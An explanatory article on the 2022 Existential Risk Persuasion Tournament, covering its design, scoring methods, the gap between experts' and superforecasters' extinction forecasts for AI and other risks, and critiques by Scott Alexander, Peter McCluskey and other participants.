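# Critiques of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by Scott Alexander and by its participants

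## The tournament, its results and its critics

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, paid 169 people to estimate the chance that nuclear war, artificial intelligence and other threats would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and the rest were experts on particular risks. FRI also offered money for persuading other participants. When the tournament ended, the AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. FRI published the results in July 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander and the participant Peter McCluskey each published a critical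 account that month.

### Purpose and participants

FRI is led by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments first identified superforecasters. Karger explained how the XPT began in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made one of those risks vivid. Many people cited Ord's table, but it gave the opinions of one person, who could not be a specialist in every field it covered. Karger and Tetlock found no systematic survey to compare it with.

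The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the organisers also wanted to study forecasting itself. They collected forecasts for near and distant dates from the same people so that they could later check whether those who were right about 2024 were also right about 2030 and 2050.

The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of Tetlock's research. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with FRI, each had either received that label in a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues or finished near the top of a later short-run tournament held by the company. Questions in such tournaments typically concern the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold. They resolve within about two years, and nobody had tested superforecasters on events decades away.

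FRI recruited its experts through advertisements and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. It classed them by field, so an AI researcher counted as a domain expert on the AI questions and as a non-domain expert on nuclear war. Generalists who study existential risk as a whole formed a separate category. The experts varied widely in seniority. Of the 14 classed as experts on biological risk, eight were graduate students and one was a professor. Williams warns against treating the group as a sample of the field, because some of the recruitment channels led to people who already worried about existential risk. A reader who commented on FRI's announcement quoted a figure from the full report that is consistent with this: about 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism,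 a philanthropic movement in which concern about existential risk is common.

FRI's posts give different sizes for the two groups. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams must be right, since Hadshar's table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Williams also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey at the start.

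### The questions

FRI spent about six months on definitions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that earlier writers had used phrases like "AI risk" for anything from public annoyance with the technology to human extinction, which made their estimates impossible to compare. The XPT defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall of the human population below 5,000. Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

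FRI treated pathogens and climate change differently from the other subjects. It kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the debates because it feared that participants would work out and write down dangerous ideas. It asked those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, with no discussion and no written reasons. It did not ask for estimates of catastrophe or extinction from climate change, because climate experts had told the organisers that the damage would come too slowly to meet the five-year definition.

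Participants also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. These covered possible early signs of the larger risks, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI experiment, and other measures of change, such as the number of countries with biological weapons programmes.

Sources differ on the number of questions. McCluskey gives 59. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which organised the tournament, gives 172 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its review of the forecasts that had resolved by mid-2025. The review does not explain the larger number, but it still uses a numbering that fits McCluskey's total, since question 51 is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. McCluskey probably counted numbered questions, while FRI counted each part and each date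 separately. "Will AI cause human extinction?" would then be one question for McCluskey and three for FRI, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The totals fit this explanation, since 172 is a little under three times 59. The figure of 59 better reflects how much participants had to read and argue about, though they still had to give a separate forecast for each date.

### The four stages

Karger described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris as four stages, and the posts by Williams and Hadshar are consistent with that outline.

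1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. FRI put the participants into teams of their own kind. Superforecasters worked with superforecasters, and experts worked with other experts from all the fields, so that a nuclear specialist might share a team with an AI specialist. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts. The two groups now argued directly, and everyone could revise again.
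4. Each team looked at the work of other teams, and the participants made their final forecasts. Updating stopped on 31 October 2022.

FRI asked for written reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and the participants wrote more than five million words. The teams also summarized their discussions in shared documents that FRI called wikis. Each wiki gave the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower figures that the team found plausible, and the main points of disagreement. The teams exchanged these wikis in the last stage.

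FRI could score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against actual events. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

Participants worked in teams, so each could observe only part of the tournament. McCluskey remarks that he was aware of only a small fraction of the 169 people involved. The same must be true of every other participant who has described the tournament, which is a reason to check their impressions against FRI's totals.

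### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives the median forecasts from the end of the tournament. The any-cause rows combine forecasts from experts in the different fields, and the AI rows cover only AI experts, about 30 of whom answered.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
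| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters was widest on AI in percentage points, and both Alexander and McCluskey concentrated on it, but it was less unusual as a ratio. Karger reports that nuclear experts put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.5% and superforecasters put it at 0.07%, about a sevenfold difference. The ratio was far larger for pathogens, where Williams reports 1.01% from the biological experts and 0.012% from the superforecasters, although only seven of the biological experts answered the final survey. The two groups agreed almost exactly on natural causes such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%. Both could start from the frequency of impacts in long records. They disagreed about the dangers that people create, which have no such record.

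The gap between the two groups on AI also changes with the date. According to Hadshar, the experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050, while the superforecasters put it at 0.0001% and 0.03%. The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100. In percentage points, however, the gap grows over the same period, because both groups expected most of the danger to come later. Much of the dispute concerned timing, which the eightfold difference for 2100 does not show on its own.

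Karger warned that all of these figures could be too high or too low. Most research on forecasting concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%, and nobody has established a good method for eliciting estimates far below 1%. He thinks the figures are mainly useful as a reference point for people who want to say where they disagree.

Alexander and McCluskey discussed the first version of the results, a working paper of about 800 pages. A much shorter, peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), has since appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Its central findings are the same. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The article also offers a psychological explanation for the stalemate,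 which the critics could not address when they wrote in 2023.

### The critics

McCluskey took part in the XPT as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most of the others. The archive of his Bayesian Investor Blog (2026) dates his post on the tournament to 17 July 2023. His main complaint is that the debate never reached the real disagreement about AI. He met no expert who seemed to have substantial knowledge of machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He found that many superforecasters saw the recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely at why he disagreed because the discussion was spread over too many questions. He concluded that the superforecasters' low estimates gave him little reason to change his own.

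Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*, did not take part in the tournament and already considered AI a serious threat to human survival. An index of the newsletter's archive dates his post to 20 July 2023 (under *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*), and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released an audio version, *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), five days later. He begins with the two groups' failure to converge, which he had not expected because FRI had combined the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and paid for accuracy. He suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on many other questions. Most of the post is about how far someone whose own estimate is well above both groups' should move towards theirs.

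Alexander wrote three days after McCluskey and quoted his account at length. He adds no evidence of his own about what happened inside the teams, so any claim about the quality of the experts or the debate that appears in both posts rests on McCluskey, who saw only part of the tournament. Some of the readers who replied to Alexander were arguing with McCluskey's anecdotes. One of them discussed a participant who had doubted that an AI could ever understand causality until McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Alexander's reasoning about how to respond to the forecasts does not depend on McCluskey's testimony.

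Other participants also described their experiences, mostly in comments under Alexander's post and FRI's announcement. One disagreed with McCluskey about AI, and thought that the people worried about it had only a surface understanding of machine learning, but agreed that the format could not handle so deep a dispute. Another, who dropped out after the early rounds, wrote down what he remembered before reading Alexander's article, so the article could not have influenced his account. A biology expert described failing to persuade the superforecasters about engineered diseases, partly because FRI's rule on dangerous information kept the relevant arguments out of the discussion. These commenters are a self-selected handful of the 169 participants, and people who found the tournament frustrating may have been more likely to write about it. Their comments are most useful where several people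 from different teams describe the same problem, or where FRI's data can confirm it.

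## What forecasters were paid for and how hard they worked

Alexander described the tournament's participants as "correctly incentivized", and FRI did pay for accuracy as well as for persuasion. Karger explained the payments to Rodriguez and Harris. FRI held back part of its grant to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and again in 2030. On the risks by 2100, it asked each participant for a personal estimate and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say, but it paid only for the two predictions. The published medians that made the headlines, including the 3% and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, come from the unpaid personal estimates.

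Summaries of the XPT tend to blur which forecasts were rewarded. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the full report, refers in its abstract to "incentivizing thoughtful forecasts, explanations, persuasion, and updating". Hadshar lists the rewards as one of the advantages of the XPT's AI forecasts over earlier surveys, but FRI did not reward the forecasts behind the medians in Hadshar's table. It simply asked people what they thought, as earlier surveys had done.

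### How reciprocal scoring works

When a question resolves soon, organisers can use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score if they report what they believe. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is one such rule. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p.

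This does not work for forecasts about 2100. Karger pointed out that few people care about a $10 prize so far in the future. Extinction creates a further problem, which *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) illustrates with a firm that may go bankrupt. A manager asks an adviser for the chance of bankruptcy next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm cannot pay, so the adviser can profit only if the firm survives, and does best by reporting zero. Someone forecasting human extinction has the same incentive, because they can be paid only if humanity survives.

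Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a substitute in which the organiser divides skilled forecasters into independent groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows. The organiser can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered.

The method has an obvious weakness, which is that forecasters can do as well by being lazy as by working hard. The 2021 paper illustrates this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on one of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their answer.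 But if Anna always works hard and the others know it, Bob and Charlie must do the same work to find her answer and match it.

This solution assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. XPT participants had plenty of evidence against this, since they spent months arguing with people who had studied the same questions and arrived at very different forecasts.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters, with weight π, which represents the prize. The best report is then a weighted average:

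f = (α × best estimate of the truth + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

Forecasters who think the others are right on average expect the panel's median to match their own belief, so reporting that belief honestly doesn't hurt their expected score. But suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% and expects the median to be 1%. If the median is 1%, predicting 10% brings a penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081, while predicting 1% brings none. A forecaster who gave equal weight to honesty and to winning the prize would report 5.5%, which misstates their belief and is also a poor prediction of the median.

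The XPT avoided this conflict by asking for the belief and the prediction separately. The person in the example could give 10% as their belief and 1% as their prediction. So although critics are right that reciprocal scoring pays people to guess the consensus, this does not show that the rewards distorted the published medians. Separating the questions did mean that nobody had a financial reason to think hard about the 10%.

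### The evidence for the method

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in an experiment with 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group knew that a random draw would decide the $100 bonuses. In a second group, the bonuses went to the people with the best Brier scores. In the third, the reciprocal scoring group, they went to the people who came closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters. The median error, on a standardised scale where lower is better, was −0.34 for the random draw, −0.53 for the Brier score and −0.52 for reciprocal scoring. Rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters thus worked about as well as rewarding them for predicting the actual outcomes, and both beat the random draw. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring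 did slightly worse than the Brier score but still better than the random draw.

Lehmann objects that this experiment did not test the method as its designers describe it. Members of the public predicted the forecasts of a proven panel, which they could reasonably treat as a stand-in for the truth, whereas in reciprocal scoring, groups of similar skill predict each other's forecasts. Skilled forecasters might also collude more easily, or withhold what they know if they doubt that the other group knows it. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. More encouragingly for the XPT, the review includes a finding by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov and colleagues that scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved their judgments of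 improbable events about as much as the Brier score did.

In the second study in the 2021 paper, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven (37%) said they sometimes had not, but estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by an average of only 15%.

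The same study illustrates that agreement among forecasters is little guarantee of accuracy. Their combined median for American COVID-19 deaths was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The organisers knew about this limit before the XPT began. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's plan for such tournaments, calls measures of this kind a "silver standard" and warns that teams may agree because they share a misconception.

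### Does predicting other people indicate good judgment?

The Forecasting Research Institute also used the predictions to measure intersubjective accuracy, or how well each participant predicted other participants' judgments. It reports that the people who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. It is unclear whether this supports the low estimates. Hadshar mentions some evidence that people who score well on this measure also forecast short-run events well, but nobody knows whether the same is true for events decades away.

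The pattern could easily arise without any difference in skill. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so those whose own view is close to the median will tend to predict it well. The squared penalty also puts people with high estimates at a disadvantage, because it is based on the distance from the median in percentage points. Suppose the median is 0.38% and two people each predict that it will match their own belief. One believes 0.001% and is wrong by a factor of 380. The other believes 10% and is wrong by a factor of only 26, but receives a penalty about 640 times as large. If FRI scored the XPT's predictions as the 2021 paper proposes, low estimates and good scores would tend to go together whatever the true risk was.

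The peer-reviewed article on the XPT reports that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This is little evidence about whether they misjudged AI risk itself, because a person could know exactly what everyone else believes about a question that nobody can answer.

Lehmann gives an example of how such a scheme can lose knowledge. Two players earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. One recognises an Iberian lynx but expects the other to see only a lynx, so they write "lynx". The designers of reciprocal scoring reply that large teams make private knowledge rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this calculation is about facts that others may not have found. In the dispute over AI, many participants had heard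 the arguments and rejected them, which a larger team would not change.

### Published estimates as anchors

FRI's background material quoted earlier estimates to participants. One reader of the report found seven estimates for AI, four of which were exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had stayed near that number. The material also mentioned Toby Ord's 10% and a similar figure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A participant who put extinction from AI at 22% thought that many people took those figures as the extreme "doomer" position and did not want to go above them.

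The suspected ceiling at 10% would not have changed the medians, since someone who wrote 10% instead of 22% would still be above both 3% and 0.38%. The suspected anchor at 5% could have raised them by drawing up people who would otherwise have given much lower numbers. The superforecasters' median was less than a tenth of 5%, so the anchor cannot have kept most of them near 5%, but it could have raised their estimates somewhat. Earlier estimates are also legitimate evidence, and a participant who moved towards them may have had good reasons. Another participant recalled that roughly an eighth of the group had borrowed the structure of Carlsmith's calculation and put in their own numbers, which takes more thought than copying his answer.

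Some participants copied others' forecasts, including a biology expert who admitted to going along with everyone else's predictions on AI. Such answers do not affect the experts' 3% forecast, because it comes only from AI experts.

### The trouble with small probabilities

A survey of the public raises a larger doubt about the numbers. FRI asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, and their median answers were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, from a coin toss (1 in 2) to a newborn's chance of becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers.

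The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey does not show which of the two mattered. Some readers of FRI's announcement thought the very small probabilities among the examples had pulled the answers down, while others thought that people treat "0.1%" as a small number and "1 in 1,000" as a large one. An FRI employee, giving a personal view, expected a weaker effect among the XPT's participants, since the experts mostly had settled opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect could still be large. If the format had shifted both groups' estimates by the same factor, it would have changed the estimates themselves but not the ratio between them.

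Examples can also improve a guess. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After Karger mentioned that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez moved to 1 in 70,000. That was close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. But extinction has no known frequency against which to check a guess.

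These problems matter to people who use the forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the XPT as the "gold standard" for estimating the danger of biological catastrophes. Karger advises adding more uncertainty to this kind of modelling, because nobody knows how much the way forecasters were asked affected their answers.

The superforecasters' record does not settle the matter either, because skill at small probabilities barely affects the Brier score. Suppose that some events each have a true chance of 3%, and that one forecaster always says 3% while another always says 0.38%. The second forecaster's average penalty is only 0.0007 higher per question. Being five percentage points out on an ordinary question adds an average of 0.0025 to the penalty, more than three times as much. A person could therefore become a superforecaster by predicting elections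 and commodity prices well while being wrong by a factor of eight about rare events.

It would take about 680 independent questions for the average difference between these two forecasters to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. A logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, would need about 390 because it punishes confident mistakes more heavily. Only 38 XPT questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and many of them were not about rare events. The superforecasters' record is therefore weak evidence that they are good at estimating small probabilities, though it does not show that they are bad at it, and the experts had no comparable record.

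In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues said the challenges for a tournament on existential risk included finding suitable scoring rules for very small probabilities and giving forecasters practice at judging chances below 1%. Karger later conceded that the XPT "largely papered over" the question of how best to elicit such forecasts and used the standard approach.

### Effort and dropout

Since the payments did not reward careful personal estimates, the quality of those estimates depended on how seriously people took the task. Several participants thought many did not take it seriously enough. One wrote under Alexander's post that the discussion was barely better than ordinary internet argument and that only about a third of the group joined in. Another remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also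 happened by 2050. One forecaster estimated that fewer than 100 future humans would ever live. A third participant, apparently from a different team, had seen answers just as strange.

These anecdotes come from only a few people, but those people were on more than one team and describe specific mistakes. A handful of absurd answers would barely move a median. Low participation in the discussion is more serious. Karger and colleagues had recommended in 2021 that organisers prevent laziness by requiring everyone to contribute regularly and visibly to the team's analysis. If only a third of a team took part, that safeguard failed for that team.

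The participant who dropped out early said he put a lot of thought into his first forecasts, then lost interest when nobody on his team, himself included, started a discussion. He also found it tedious to reword the same general scepticism for about 60 slightly different questions, and compared the experience to a push poll, a survey that tries to influence the people who answer it. He described himself as neither an academic nor a superforecaster. He did not know whether FRI had used his answers, but if it had, it must have counted him as an expert.

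Diligent participants also struggled. One, who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. The dozen teammates, mostly anonymous usernames, often took more than a week to give feedback, and by then this person had forgotten the details. Another participant sometimes found the tournament a drag but continued because they felt committed, believed forecasting was valuable and wanted the prize money.

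Another participant had a better experience and told the early dropout that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, after the dropout had left. Karger, who read the exchanges as an administrator, found some "incredibly high quality" and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand", but could not say how common each kind was. Participants wrote five million words, or about 30,000 each on average, so at least some of them worked hard, but the average does not show how evenly they shared the work.

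The dropout rates are firmer evidence. A reader of FRI's announcement, citing the full report, gave them as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Williams similarly reported that half of the biology experts did not answer the final survey. The same reader suggested that entering a long tournament is a stranger choice for a busy specialist than for a hobbyist forecaster, so the experts who entered may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including extinction through AI. This is a guess, since no one tested the experts' personalities.

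Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the dropouts were a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the overall estimates. The people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts, and he thought those who left would not have changed theirs much either. This is reasonable, but the experts who left may have held different views from the start, in which case the final median would describe only the more persistent half. Comparing the two groups' opening forecasts would be a better test than guessing how those who left would have responded to debate.

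He answered the complaint about effort by saying that critics could make it about any study of experts, and that the XPT's participants were more engaged than those in earlier studies of these risks. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the participants put in enough effort. The comparison with earlier surveys also favors the XPT less than it seems to, because the XPT asked for much more work on many more questions.

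Karger conceded more about recruitment. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged their expertise from their publications and work history. FRI chose more specialists for the subjects with more questions, which is why AI had the largest group. He called the result a convenience sample, accepted the criticisms that it was young and tied to effective altruism, and said he would rather have drawn the experts from a defined population. By 2024, FRI had already changed its approach for a study of nuclear risk, surveying 100 experts instead of asking them to debate online for four months.

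## Why the debate changed few minds

During the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters moved away from the experts, from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger gave these figures in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, and called the persuasion "largely a wash". The gap between the groups shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by about a third as a ratio, from 12 to about eight.

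Even the experts' shift may have had little to do with the debate. Karger noted that the shift is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and that news about AI safety during those months may have reassured some experts. About half the experts also dropped out, which could have lowered the median even if no one changed their mind. FRI tried to encourage persuasion by paying participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates, but McCluskey says he gave those rewards little attention.

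### McCluskey's account

McCluskey blamed the format for much of the failure. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, he wrote that the first round of discussion was moderately productive but the returns fell drastically after a couple of weeks, and the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Towards the end, his team spent a lot of time writing its wiki and reading other teams' wikis, which rarely contained anything important that his team had missed. The website was also awkward. Participants had to search many pages for new comments, and they often made their forecasts invisible to others by entering things in the wrong order.

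He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's mind on the main issue. He gave two examples: at what point an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become dangerous if its goals did not match people's, and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. But FRI asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more of the 59. Karger has since agreed with part of this criticism, telling Rodriguez that FRI should have asked fewer questions and given the debate more structure.

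McCluskey most wanted to get to the disagreement about hype. He could see why many superforecasters distrusted recent progress in AI. Someone who followed AI through news headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with the great breakthrough always predicted to be about 30 years away. Sceptics also pointed to the internet, which had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey believed that the field had switched from overstating its progress to understating it, which he admits is unusual for an industry.

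He was badly prepared to argue the point. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people disagreed. His impression was that the most general AI systems had gone from matching under 1% of human thinking to about 10% in a decade, but he couldn't give sceptics solid evidence for this at the time. AI's progress since 2022 has supported his view that it was more than hype.

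McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become this century. He doubted that either group knew much about the subject that he did not, and suspected that most changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind".

One of his examples supports that suspicion. The domain experts cut their forecast of spending on the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the sceptics' forecast of $100 million for 2030. By July 2023, McCluskey had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single model from the AI company Anthropic. His own median for 2030 was $12 billion. If the experts did learn from the superforecasters here, it made their forecast worse. But few experts may have answered this question, since only two of them, along with 33 superforecasters, answered a related one on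 the amount of computation in the largest experiment. If so, one person leaving could have moved the experts' median a long way.

McCluskey thought the experts felt mild peer pressure because the superforecasters outnumbered them. He also suspected that superforecasters argued more persuasively because they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities.

People did change their minds when someone told them something new. McCluskey raised his estimate of extinction from causes outside human control from 0.01% to 2% after another participant pointed out that an alien invasion would count. An expert who replied to his post recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by offering considerations they had missed and clearing up misreadings of the questions. There may have been few new considerations to offer about AI. A participant from another team remembered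 that people discussed AI a lot, including how it might cause extinction, but they all had the same basic information and the discussion didn't change their minds.

### The sceptics' side

The person McCluskey had helped with causality later identified himself in a comment under Alexander's post and was still a sceptic. He listed 12 developments he thought would probably have to occur before AI could wipe out humanity, including superhuman AI, suitable robots, political acceptance and a failure of monitoring. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the chance of all 12 at 28% (0.9¹²), compared with 1.4% (0.7¹²) for someone who gives each step 70%.

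By this arithmetic, McCluskey could win an argument and hardly affect the forecast. If he persuaded the second person to raise one step from 70% to 90%, the forecast would rise only from 1.4% to 1.8%. He would have to win nearly all 12 arguments to close the gap. But the result depends heavily on which steps are listed. The sceptic himself allowed that AI could be dangerous without some of them, and removing any unnecessary step would raise the forecast.

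At least one superforecaster had a doctorate in machine learning, although McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in the field. This superforecaster argued under Alexander's post that the world's governments would lack the means to exterminate humanity even if they all conspired to do it. He said that they have too few nuclear weapons, and that a pandemic would need to be as lethal as Ebola and as infectious as a cold. In his view, the more than 5,000 people in uncontacted tribes would alone be enough to prevent extinction as the XPT defined it. He also expected society to hand control to machines slowly, and thought there would be several competing AIs instead of one.

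Most of these points concern logistics, biology and economics, so better experts in machine learning might not have settled them. They also apply better to known weapons than to whatever a superhuman AI might invent. Another superforecaster, who also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, allowed for unknown methods and estimated the risk at about 3%, the same as the AI experts did.

The participant who found the AI-worried camp shallow on machine learning also said its members had not engaged with serious critics such as the researcher Quintin Pope. He thought the format worked well enough where people differed by degree but badly where they disagreed about fundamentals, as they did on AI. His complaint about the AI-worried camp was the same one McCluskey made about the other side.

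FRI's rules on hazardous information hampered the biology expert, which may help explain the very wide gap on pathogens. The rules explain little of the gap on AI, where participants could discuss the arguments much more freely.

### Fatigue and team loyalty

Several participants blamed fatigue. One said that by the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working for months, and FRI no longer required them to post in the forum as it had in the first team stage. Another saw participation fall sharply after the first round, until only about 20% of the group was still discussing and many questions had only two or three answers. A software engineer changed a few forecasts during the debate within his own team but saw little movement after the teams exchanged their write-ups. He admitted that his own laziness might be the reason.

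These accounts agree with McCluskey's on the timing. Participants did their most useful arguing early, when FRI had put superforecasters and experts in separate groups, and were already tired by the time the two groups met.

The participant who raised the fatigue problem thought other causes mattered more. He suspected that experts were inclined to overrate the risks and superforecasters to underrate them, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both groups stubborn. Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls to examine the disagreements. Karger conceded that FRI had not put people in a room together, required them to spend two hours on a call or guided them towards the source of a dispute.

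### The organisers' psychological explanation

In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on the format. They write that the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities in proportion to the strength of the evidence. It is less puzzling if they were "boundedly rational", reasoning with limited time and ability, and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Little restrains this habit on questions about 2100, because nobody expects to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

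As evidence, the article reports that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. The first finding fits the explanation but also fits an honest belief that AI will become dangerous later. Karger told Rodriguez that a flat line and the beginning of an exponential curve are hard to tell apart. Both findings are about the worried side, but a general tendency to seek confirmation should also affect sceptics.

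The stalemate is also less puzzling for Bayesians than the article suggests. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely to appear in a world where AI causes extinction as in one where it does not. An argument the superforecaster has already heard, or one that people seem about equally likely to think of in either world, does not provide that evidence. Two careful Bayesians who start with different assumptions can therefore talk for months and still disagree widely.

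Experiments could separate some of these explanations. If fatigue and a scattered format caused the stalemate, a guided debate on AI alone should bring forecasts closer together. If ignorance caused it, forecasts should converge once people can state the other side's case accurately. Confirmation-seeking is harder to test, because a biased person and a Bayesian with different assumptions may both ignore the same argument. Researchers could ask people in advance what evidence would change their forecasts, and by how much, then check whether they make those changes when the evidence arrives.

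### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

FRI ran much of this test in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find the sources of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight-week project. FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI found the concerned experts through effective altruism circles and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

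The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls, with help from moderators. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI's definition included extinction and a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

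| Median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecasts. Debate does not fully explain this change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed it to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

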